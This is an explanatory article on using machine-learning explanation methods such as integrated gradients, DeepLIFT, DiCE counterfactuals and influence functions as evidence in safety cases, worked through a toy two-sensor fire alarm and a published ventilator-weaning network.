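# Using machine-learning explanation methods in safety engineering

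## Safety engineering and the five kinds of explanation method

Safety engineering aims to keep the harm a system could cause within acceptable limits. Safety engineers work on aircraft, railways, chemical plants, cars and medical devices, and they follow much the same steps in each field: identify how the system could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, set requirements, gather evidence that the system meets them, argue from that evidence that the system is safe enough, and monitor it in use. Machine-learned models now do part of the work in many such systems, such as picking out pedestrians in a camera image or flagging a tumour on a scan. Nobody wrote down the rules these models use to reach their outputs. Explanation methods, which researchers call explainable AI (XAI), relate a model's output to its inputs or internal values, and safety engineers have begun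 to use the results as evidence.

### From hazards to a safety case

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. In intensive care, removing a patient's breathing tube too early is a hazard. For a fire alarm, the obvious hazard is a fire that spreads without people in the building hearing an alarm. A less obvious one is a run of false alarms, after which people ignore the bell. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Engineers usually rate each on a short scale and combine the ratings, so frequent bruises and a rare explosion may both need action, though usually of different kinds.

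Suppose a smoke sensor misses one fire in a hundred. If two such sensors fail independently, they will both miss only one fire in ten thousand. But a single event can disable both, such as a decorator painting over them. Much of a safety engineer's work is anticipating such shared causes of failure before they do harm.

A safety requirement is a condition the system must meet so that the risk from a hazard is acceptable. Here, one requirement might be that the alarm sounds whenever at least one sensor detects smoke. Evidence that the system meets it would include laboratory tests of each sensor, a test with either sensor disconnected, and maintenance records. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes two layers of protection: techniques that prevent a hazard or make it less likely, and safety measures in case something fails anyway.

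All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A safety case differs from a folder of test reports because it must include an argument for why the reports together justify the conclusion. The scope is equally important, because a safety case for a smoke alarm in an office does not carry over to a bakery, where steam and flour dust reach the sensors every morning.

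Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that links the claims of a safety case to sub-claims and evidence. The top box holds the overall claim, for instance that the alarm is acceptably safe in this office. Below it, a "strategy" box shows how the claim is broken down, perhaps hazard by hazard. The sub-claims come next, and each finished branch ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Side boxes record context and assumptions, including the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A reviewer can check at each line whether the lower box supports the upper one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses a closely related notation, which builds the same kind of tree from claims, arguments and evidence.

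Safety cases are widely used, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that they work. It reports the criticism that they give false assurance when an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review. Most practitioners nevertheless consider them effective. A safety case also goes out of date as conditions change, for example when sensors gather dust or tenants put up partition walls. Operators who log faults and near misses will sometimes have to re-examine an argument that was sound when it was approved.

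### What changes with a learned model

Conventional software suits this way of working. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes its life cycle, in which developers define requirements, turn them into a design, write the code, and test the parts as they join them into a whole. For a critical system, they define and refine the key safety requirements at each stage, and a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Developers of a learned model instead choose data, train the model, count its right and wrong outputs, then adjust something and train again until the figures satisfy them.

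Machine-learned models lack a written specification. Nobody has defined "pedestrian" completely enough to program it, so labelled images serve as the definition, and any gap in the images is a gap in the requirement. Engineers also cannot read the model's logic, because it is stored as millions of numbers, and the features these numbers encode need not match those a person would use. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is turned green. They call the example arguably artificial, but a reviewer could not have predicted this failure from good accuracy on ordinary photographs.

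Engineers have kept the established process despite this problem. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on it and sorts the evidence for a learned component into four categories. Formal verification also helps with part of the problem. It can prove that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and someone has to state the property to prove, so the problem of the missing specification remains.

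Explanations could help safety engineering in four ways. They could help developers find hazards that nobody had listed. For example, a pedestrian detector that depends on the kerb may fail on a road without one. They could support validation by showing which features a model relies on, since two models with the same accuracy may rely on quite different ones. After an accident, they could help investigators trace the cause, down to the part of the input that determined the model's decision. And they could help an operator, such as a doctor, decide whether to follow a recommendation.

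McDermid and colleagues base the choice of method for each job on who needs the explanation and when. A regulator needs an explanation of the whole model before approval. An investigator may need an explanation of one output after the event, and a doctor needs one while the patient is still in the room. They doubt that an immediate explanation would be of practical use to the driver of a self-driving car. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the driving literature and found explanation techniques in model design, monitoring and validation, among other places. *Explainable AI* (2026) goes further and proposes an audit trail for certification, in which inconsistent explanations would count as a sign that the model is uncertain.

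All four jobs call for caution. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that explanations could give a certification authority confidence, but notes that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct are still lacking. McDermid and colleagues argue that the methods describe how a model arrives at an output but cannot justify it. If a model was trained on one hospital's records, for example, the people who chose those records have to justify that choice.

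### The five methods on a two-sensor fire alarm

Most of the methods date from 2013 to 2017. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded what changed inside a network, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to mark the pixels that mattered to a classification. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, appeared in 2016. Integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations for machine learning followed in 2017. Some of the mathematics is older. Integrated gradients applies a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 for sharing the cost of a joint project.

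A toy system is enough to show what each method delivers. The one used here is a fire alarm with two redundant smoke sensors, s1 and s2, each reading between 0 (clear air) and 1 (dense smoke). The output is min(1, s1 + s2), the sum of the readings capped at 1. In this example, both sensors read 1, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with the same behaviour to show where earlier methods fail. The alarm's rule is short enough that anyone can check an explanation against it, which nobody can do with a large network.

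**Gradient-based attribution.** An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Gradient-based methods derive this score from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. If s1 drops from 1 to 0.99, the sum drops to 1.99, which is still over the cap, so the output stays at 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for s1, and likewise for s2. For an image, this calculation gives each pixel a score. Text needs a different approach because a word can't be changed very slightly. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for language models, which takes the gradient with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

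Integrated gradients is the variant that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed to cope with flat stretches like the one above the cap. It needs a baseline, the reference input against which the method measures contributions. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of part i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

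The formula averages the gradient for part i along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in part i from baseline to input. A natural baseline for the alarm is clear air, (0, 0).

1. A point on the path is (α, α), with α running from 0 to 1, so the sum of the readings there is 2α.
2. While α is below 0.5 the sum is under the cap, the output is 2α, and the gradient for each sensor is 1.
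3. Above 0.5 the output stays at 1 and both gradients are 0.
4. The integral is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Each reading has moved by 1, so each sensor scores 0.5.

The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They also prove that, among single-path methods, only the one that follows the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles and values. A path that raised s1 first and then s2 would give s1 a score of 1 and s2 a score of 0. On a real network, 20 to 300 evaluations along the line approximate the integral.

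The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), both scores are 0, because s1 does not change and s2 changes only where the output is flat. Kinks can also cause problems. The path for this alarm crosses the kink at a single point, which does not affect the integral. But if the alarm's output were the larger of the two readings, the kink would run along the whole diagonal, and the gradient would not exist anywhere on the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that common networks may not have the continuous gradients that path methods assume.

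**Occlusion.** An engineer who uses occlusion hides or replaces part of an input and measures how the output changes. If the output is min(1, s1 + s2) and both sensors read 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. Each sensor covers for the other, so testing them one at a time can make both look unimportant. Hiding both lowers the output to 0 and reveals the redundancy, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, and an image divided into 20 patches already has more than a million. The choice of replacement can also affect the result. Lee and colleagues caution that prompts with masked or altered words can be unlike normal text, so a model's answer may change because the input is odd rather than because the missing words were important.

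**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual is a changed input, close to the original, that produces a different output. Suppose the bell rings only when the output is above 0.5. To silence it, the sum of the readings must fall from 2 to 0.5. This reduction of 1.5 is a safety margin, since the bell stops only once the sensors lose three quarters of their combined signal. The nearest counterfactual depends on how one measures distance. The inputs (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) are equally near by total change, but (0.25, 0.25) is the nearest by straight-line distance. Counterfactual prompting applies the technique to language models by changing one element of the prompt, such as a patient's age, and comparing the answers.

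**Surrogate models.** A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate a more complex one. For example, we can use least squares to fit a linear formula to the alarm's output in the four on/off states (0 with both sensors off, 1 in the other three). The output averages 1 when s1 is on and 0.5 when it is off, so s1 gets a weight of 0.5, and by symmetry so does s2. A constant of 0.25 makes the average prediction equal the average output. The resulting formula, 0.25 + 0.5 s1 + 0.5 s2, predicts 0.25 with both sensors off, 0.75 with one on and 1.25 with both on. Each prediction is wrong by 0.25, and the last exceeds the alarm's maximum output of 1.

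Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates, and a surrogate can do well on one measure but poorly on the other. With the bell set to ring above 0.5, the surrogate agrees with the alarm in all four states despite its numerical errors. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes it wrong in two of them, because it outputs 0.75 when only one sensor is active.

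**Embedding analysis.** The alarm has one internal value, the sum before the cap. It is 2 when both sensors are active and 1 when only one is, while the output is 1 in both cases. An engineer who records the sum during a smoke test can discover that one sensor has failed before the other does. A neural network's embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and analysts look for clusters or directions among them. Lee and colleagues describe studies that average the internal vectors for invented and for factual answers to find a direction that separates the two. Information in an embedding does not necessarily affect the output, just as the alarm's cap discards the difference between 1 and 2.

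| Method | What it measures | Result at (1, 1) | Conclusion that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change in one reading | 0 and 0 | The sensors have no influence |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Each sensor's share of the rise from clear air | 0.5 and 0.5 | Losing one sensor would halve the output |
| Occlusion of one sensor | Effect of losing that sensor | No change | Both sensors could go |
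| Counterfactual | Smallest change that silences the bell | Total reduction of 1.5 | The alarm will fail in just this way |
| Linear surrogate | Average effect of each sensor over four states | 0.5 and 0.5, with errors of 0.25 | A second sensor adds another half to the output |
| Internal value | Combined signal before the cap | 2, against 1 for one sensor | The bell rings louder with two |

These results do not contradict each other, because each method measures something different. A score of 0 is correct for a small change at the present readings, and 0.5 is correct for the whole rise from clear air. Engineers therefore have to define the safety requirement before choosing a method. If the alarm must still work after losing one sensor, occlusion tests this directly, and someone who relied on the integrated gradients score would reach the wrong conclusion. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,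 Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the baseline and similar choices along with the scores. Methods often disagree in practice. In one comparison they cite, which covered six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Explanations can also be local, concerning a single output, or global, concerning the whole model. The gradients of 0 are local, since each would be 1 at readings of (0.3, 0.3), which are below the cap. The surrogate over the four states is global. Fitting it only to readings close to (1, 1), as LIME does, would make it a local explanation with a constant of 1 and no weight on either sensor. McDermid and colleagues note that local methods are far more common for complex models. This is awkward for a safety case, because its claims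 cover every input within its scope. Engineers can collect many local explanations and look for patterns, but the argument then depends on how they picked the inputs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, and a reviewer of a safety case is in much the same position.

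User studies do not establish whether an explanation is faithful to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. A trial in which doctors make better decisions with an explanation on the screen is therefore evidence that the display is useful, but not that the explanation is faithful.

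Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation implies. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

One explanation in the alarm example is "sensor 1 set off the alarm". A sufficiency test keeps only the parts named in the explanation and measures how far the output falls. With sensor 1 alone, the output stays at 1, the best possible result. A comprehensiveness test removes the named parts instead. Without sensor 1, the output also stays at 1, but in this test that is the worst possible result, because the explanation omits the sensor that keeps the alarm on.

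The third test, infidelity, is the squared difference between the change the scores predict and the actual change. When the tester removes one sensor, the output stays the same. The gradient scores of 0 predict this correctly, while integrated gradients predicts a fall of 0.5, giving an error of 0.25. When the tester removes both sensors, the output falls by 1, as integrated gradients predicts, but the gradient scores have an error of 1. Which explanation counts as more faithful therefore depends on which sensors the tester removes.

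Shanklin and colleagues retain the notion of faithfulness but argue that an evaluator has to justify the choice of test from what the explanation claims and the setting in which people will use it. For a requirement about single sensor failures, the test would remove one sensor at a time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is more reserved and calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since conclusions about it can vary across tasks and models.

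Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be faithful everywhere, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs. A claim limited in this way fits into a safety case, which already has a stated scope. For example, a reviewer could check the claim that, for daytime images from a particular camera, covering the highlighted region changed the output in 95 of 100 test images. The safety engineer would still have to say what happened in the other five.

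## Feature scores and counterfactual patients in a safety argument for ventilator weaning

A ventilator uses a tube in the windpipe to move air in and out of the lungs of intensive-care patients who cannot breathe unaided. Weaning returns the work of breathing to the patient and ends with extubation, the removal of the tube. If staff remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back, sometimes urgently, while removing it too late prolongs the patient's discomfort and the risk of complications such as pneumonia. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts whether a patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. Three pieces of evidence in the safety case come from explanation methods.

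The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". This covers both hazards but sets no limits. Unless it specifies how many hours early a prediction may come, and how often early predictions may occur, a reviewer cannot tell from a test result whether the network meets it.

The data come from MIMIC-III, a freely available database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) describe the patient selection in an earlier paper on the model, *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They started with 8,860 admissions and kept the 7,328 adults who left hospital alive. They then dropped 4,643 of these because at least one of the 25 input features was missing or obviously wrong. They also removed 137 patients who had needed the ventilator for less than eight hours, and 249 whose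 extubation had failed (staff had to reinsert the tube within 48 hours). Of the remaining 2,299, they used 1,839 for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing. Each patient contributes one record per hour. The network turns a record into a number between 0 and 1, and a number above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue.

The 249 failed extubations matter for the safety case because they probably include the early extubations that the requirement should prevent. The 2021 paper excluded these patients before setting aside the test group, so its test results don't show how the network performs on them.

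### Choosing the network

Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The convolutional network reached 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, 0.826 for a support vector machine and 0.808 for a decision tree. People can often read a decision tree or a logistic regression directly, and some researchers would allow only such models in safety-critical work. Jia and colleagues would also prefer a readable model if it performed about as well, but they judged the gap large enough to choose the network and explain it afterwards.

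The convolutional network's lead in AUC over the other models may be smaller than it looks. In the results that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, every other model's AUC almost equals its recall, the share of positive cases it finds. A plain neural network has an AUC of 0.76 and a recall of 76%, and a random forest has 0.77 and 77%, but the convolutional network has 0.94 and 86%. This pattern would arise if Jia and colleagues calculated the other models' AUCs from yes/no answers instead of scores, and averaged recall over both classes. An AUC calculated from yes/no answers is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is usually lower than the AUC calculated from scores.

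This is an inference, since the paper does not describe the calculation, but other results are consistent with it. The random forest was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network (87% against 86%). On the same data, McDermid and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 for a deep network without convolutions. The 2022 paper gives new AUCs for the competing models but no recall figures, so readers cannot repeat the check with its results.

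### Influence functions and the failed extubations

Some clinical literature suggests that extubation can fail because it was done too early. If so, training on these patients' records leads the network to recommend extubation too early. To examine this, Jia and colleagues trained one network with the failed-extubation patients and one without them. Accuracy changed only slightly. They then picked a test record on which the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed extubations correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation.

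To find the training records responsible, one could delete each in turn and retrain the network, which is impractical for a large data set. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It calculates how the error on a test record would change if one training record counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

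Here z is the training record, L is the loss (a measure of error), and θ̂ denotes the trained network's parameters. The two gradients show how each record's loss changes with the parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts one record's gradient into a shift of the parameters.

A model with a single parameter shows the calculation. It predicts the same value θ for every patient, and its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a patient who stayed on the ventilator and 0 for one who came off. Three training patients stayed on and one came off, so training sets θ to the average of their y values, 0.75. The test patient stayed on.

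1. The gradient of the test patient's loss is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. A higher θ would reduce the error.
2. The gradient for the training patient who came off is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and H is 1.
3. The influence of that patient is −(−0.25) × 0.75 = 0.1875. It is positive, so giving the record more weight would increase the test error.
4. For a training patient who stayed on, the influence is −(−0.25) × (−0.25) = −0.0625. More weight on this record would reduce the test error.

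Deleting the harmful record confirms the result. The average rises to 1, and the error on the test patient falls to 0.

For the weaning network, the authors listed the 15 most helpful and the 15 most harmful training records for their chosen test record. Three of the harmful ones came from patients whose extubations had failed. Among the most influential records from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. The authors concluded that these patients could push the network towards predicting readiness too soon, and chose the network trained without them for validation.

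This is weak evidence for excluding failed extubations. It concerns one test record, which the authors chose because the two networks disagreed on it. Failed extubations made up about a tenth of the patients in the 2021 cohort before they were excluded. If they supplied a similar share of the training records, one or two would appear among any 15 by chance. Jia and colleagues had already excluded the same group in 2021 on clinical grounds, so the influence scores support a choice they could defend without them. The method is more useful where nobody suspects a particular group, since an engineer can start from a wrong prediction and look for what the training records that most harmed it have in common.

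### DeepLIFT and the ranking of features

DeepLIFT, the attribution method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares two runs of a network, one on the actual input and one on a reference input. It records how much each unit's value changes between the two runs, then works back from the output to divide the output's change among the inputs. It uses the network's own weights where the network multiplies by a weight, but where the network applies a nonlinear function, it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

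In the fire alarm example, both sensors read 1 and the reference is clear air. The sum of the readings rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in the sum is 0.5. Each reading rises by 1, so each sensor scores 0.5. The plain gradient gave both sensors 0, which is one reason Jia and colleagues chose DeepLIFT.

The reference input gives every feature the lowest value found in the data. No real patient has the lowest recorded heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation together with the deepest sedation, yet the network's output for this input is 0.13, which means "ready for extubation". A feature with a positive score moves the output up from 0.13, towards continued ventilation, and one with a negative score moves it down.

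Averaged over the whole data set, five features had the largest scores:

1. the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, on which 0 means alert and calm and negative values mean sedated
2. the fraction of oxygen in the air that the ventilator supplies
3. the ventilator mode, which clinicians set
4. peak inspiratory pressure, the highest airway pressure during a breath in
5. positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the airways after a breath out

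The paper compares this ranking with a published weaning checklist and draws on consultation with clinicians. The checklist's first entry is whether the patient is "cooperative and pain free", which fits the importance of sedation in the ranking, and its third covers both the oxygen fraction and PEEP. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as expected.

McDermid and colleagues trained a convolutional and a non-convolutional deep network on the same patients. The two performed similarly, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1% and AUCs of 0.94 and 0.93, but DeepLIFT ranked their features differently. Age and gender were more important in the non-convolutional network, while the convolutional one relied more on tidal volume (the depth of each breath) and ventilator mode, which a clinician would normally consider. A regulator with both rankings could ask why gender affects a weaning decision.

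The low scores are harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues took them to show that the convolutional network does not rely on attributes that could lead to bias. McDermid and colleagues call it over-simplistic to conclude that the network is less biased, because removing a protected attribute from a model rarely removes the risk of bias.

The way DeepLIFT calculates scores is a further reason for caution. Every feature was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the reference is all zeros, and a score equals the feature's value times a modified gradient. Any feature at its minimum therefore scores 0. One patient's rate of spontaneous breaths was 0, so it scored 0, although the paper notes that this feature might matter in other patients. If the data code gender as 0 and 1, everyone coded 0 scores 0 for gender, regardless of how the network uses it. Averaging scores across patients can also hide an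 effect, because positive and negative scores cancel.

### Counterfactual patients from DiCE

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for counterfactuals. In its basic form, it finds the input closest to the original whose output crosses the threshold. Jia and colleagues chose DiCE because it is one of the few methods designed to limit both the number of features changed and the size of the changes, allow only values that a feature can take (age and gender, for example, stay fixed), and offer several alternatives.

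The network's output for a 78-year-old woman was 0.93, well within the range for continued ventilation. DiCE produced three versions of her record that the network would classify as ready for extubation.

| Feature | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
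| Other changes | | Breathing rate 24 to 26, arterial oxygen 124 to 108 | Six, including oxygen fraction 100% to 40% and sedation score −1 to 0 | Oxygen saturation 98 to 96, tidal volume 541 to 560 |
| Network's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Versions 1 and 3 each change five features, and version 2 changes nine. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features must change to flip the prediction, and they consider the prediction robust for this patient. They add that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust.

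Even for this patient, five is only the smallest number of features that the search found. Some of the changes may not affect the prediction. Jia and colleagues tested one of the nine changes in version 2 by setting arterial oxygen back to its original value, and the output moved from 0.168 to 0.169. Nobody reports the same test for the small changes in versions 1 and 3. If the network still predicted readiness without those changes, three features would be enough.

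The number of changed features is also a weak measure of robustness. Small shifts in all 25 features could flip a prediction, and the prediction would score as very robust by this count even though the counterfactual is close to the original patient. The 2022 paper recommends straight-line distance, because earlier work found that robustness by this measure carries over to others. A stronger test would generate counterfactuals for every test patient, report the distribution of distances, and list the shortest ones for clinicians to inspect.

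The authors also suggest that counterfactuals could help a clinician plan the steps towards extubation, although nobody had used the model in operation. They stress that the model does not recommend treatment. This matters because PEEP and ventilator mode are machine settings, so a clinician could quickly change both and lower the network's output while the patient's lungs stayed the same.

### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

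Jia and colleagues put these results into a GSN diagram. The top claim is that the model meets the timely-extubation requirement, and two side boxes identify the model and state the requirement. The strategy below it divides the argument by development stage into four claims, about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training, and verification and validation.

The fourth claim has three sub-claims, which concern the correctness of the software, the model's performance and its clinical validity. Clinical validity divides into two objectives, robustness and clinical association, derived from the criteria of medical-device regulators. A diamond under a box marks a claim that needs further development.

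| Claim | Support in the diagram | State |
|---|---|---|
| The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm considers the trade-off between performance and explainability | AUC comparison | Developed |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions for one test record | Partly developed |
| The software is technically valid | None | Undeveloped |
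| Performance is demonstrated | AUC comparison | Developed |
| Robustness is demonstrated | Reasons for choosing DiCE, three counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |
| The clinical association is valid | Reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, feature ranking with clinical evidence | Developed |

Explanations support the claims about training, robustness and clinical association. For the last two, the argument includes a separate sub-claim that the choice of method is reasonable. This is useful because a reviewer can then challenge DeepLIFT or its reference input without disputing the ranking itself. The diamonds in the diagram show that the evidence on robustness is incomplete.

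Some boxes without a diamond also need more work. The performance claim rests on the convolutional network having the highest AUC, but the best of six models may still be unsafe. AUC also combines all thresholds, whereas a hospital would use one. Jia and colleagues report a precision of 82% for extubation readiness at a threshold of 0.5, so about 18 of every 100 predictions of readiness were wrong. A prediction one hour early counts the same in that figure as one two days early. To connect the figure with the hazard, the argument would need the distribution of these errors in hours and a limit on how early is acceptable.

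Jia and colleagues do not present the argument as sufficient for deployment. They expect that clinical trials will often be necessary as well, and that developers will regenerate the explanations whenever the model changes. They also discuss the objection that an explanation produced after training must be partly wrong, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. Explanations can describe a model's behaviour but cannot justify it, so Jia and colleagues leave clinicians to judge whether the behaviour is justified. The clinical-association claim depends heavily on that judgement.

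### What agreement with clinicians can establish

Clinicians' approval shows that the feature ranking is plausible, but they would have approved the same ranking even if DeepLIFT had misrepresented the network. The 2021 check on arterial oxygen is a small test of faithfulness to the network. The feature scored low (0.05), and restoring its original value hardly changed the output. A systematic test would change high- and low-scoring features in many patients and compare the effects with the scores.

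Clinicians could also approve a faithful ranking for the wrong reason. Suppose a doctor decides in the morning that a patient is nearly ready to have the breathing tube removed. Staff lower the PEEP, switch to a mode that supports the patient's own breaths and run a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes with little or no help for at least 30 minutes. A few hours later, they remove the tube. A network given these settings can predict the extubation from the staff's preparations without using information about the patient's condition. Clinicians would recognise its most important features because those features reflect their own routine.

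Several details suggest that the weaning network does this, though no source establishes it. Ventilator mode and PEEP are among the five highest-ranked features. All three counterfactuals change PEEP, the mode and the trial result. Two of them switch to a mode that includes pressure support, which is also one of the standard ways to run a breathing trial.

The way the data were prepared could reveal the label more directly. Jia and colleagues extended the hourly records into the period of non-invasive ventilation, when the patient breathes through a mask or similar device, and kept the non-invasive modes as values of the mode feature. The tube is already out in those hours, so the mode could act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use, because a hospital would run the model only on patients who still have a tube. They also filled gaps with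 the previous value or, if there was none, with a later one, so the record for an hour before a breathing trial could contain the result of that trial.

Such a network would be of little help against late extubation. The 2021 paper proposes using the model to prompt clinicians to start a breathing trial, but a model that predicts readiness only after a completed trial would give the prompt too late. A completed trial is also an unreliable guide to the outcome. *Improvement in the Prediction of Ventilator Weaning Outcomes* (Kuo, Chiu and colleagues, 2015) reports that 25 to 40% of patients who pass one still fail to wean.

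Developers could test the inference by retraining the network without mode, PEEP and trial results, or by measuring its performance only on hours before the first sign of weaning. If the AUC fell sharply, they would need to restate the claim of a valid clinical association, because the network would have learned to recognise one hospital's current practice, including any habit of weaning patients late.

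Later work on other data casts doubt on how stable and specific such rankings are. *Signal or noise?* (2026) examines networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained on the same data from different random starting points. All performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was only 0.57 even for normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which few parts of the signal should matter. The comparison of the two weaning networks has the same problem. Without several training runs of each, nobody can tell how much of the difference between their rankings comes from the type of network and how much from chance.

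*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) adds that many popular methods, including integrated gradients, Shapley-value methods, LIME and counterfactual explanations, give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model by cancelling noise in another input. For example, an oxygen sensor might read too high by an amount that varies from bed to bed, and the records might include this offset. A good model would subtract the offset, which would then receive a large score even though it carries no information about whether a patient is ready for extubation. DeepLIFT would behave the same way in a linear model, where its scores are the weights times the changes in the inputs. A high score can therefore be faithful to the model without demonstrating a clinical association.

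### What attribution scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, using a feature's score to infer how the output would respond if that feature changed can be no better than guessing. A reader of the feature ranking makes such an inference if they take a near-zero score for age to mean that the prediction would be the same for an older patient.

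Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if, as with the fire alarm, its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). It is linear if, in a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values from game theory, have both properties.

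A feature can have the same score in two models even though a small increase in it would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Suppose each model has a single feature that runs from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a patient at 0.5. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6 at the patient's value, and continues to rise. Model B's output also starts at 0.2, but it climbs to 0.8 when the feature is 0.3 and then falls, passing through 0.6 at the patient's value. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both models, but a small increase from the patient's value would raise model A's output and lower model B's. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

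Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the test correctly reports a rise. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it correctly reports a fall. The theorem is that

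$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models includes ones that can change shape outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature has any effect on the output nearby.

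The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over slightly altered inputs) or LIME, because they lack the two properties. The gradient still gives the correct answer if the change is small enough. DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network computes its output, so the definition of linearity does not apply to it directly. But the scores add up to the difference from the reference, and McDermid and colleagues note that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients well in most situations. In a network that processes each feature in a separate branch, models A and B would receive the same DeepLIFT score. Applying the warning to the weaning network is therefore reasonable, but it is still an inference.

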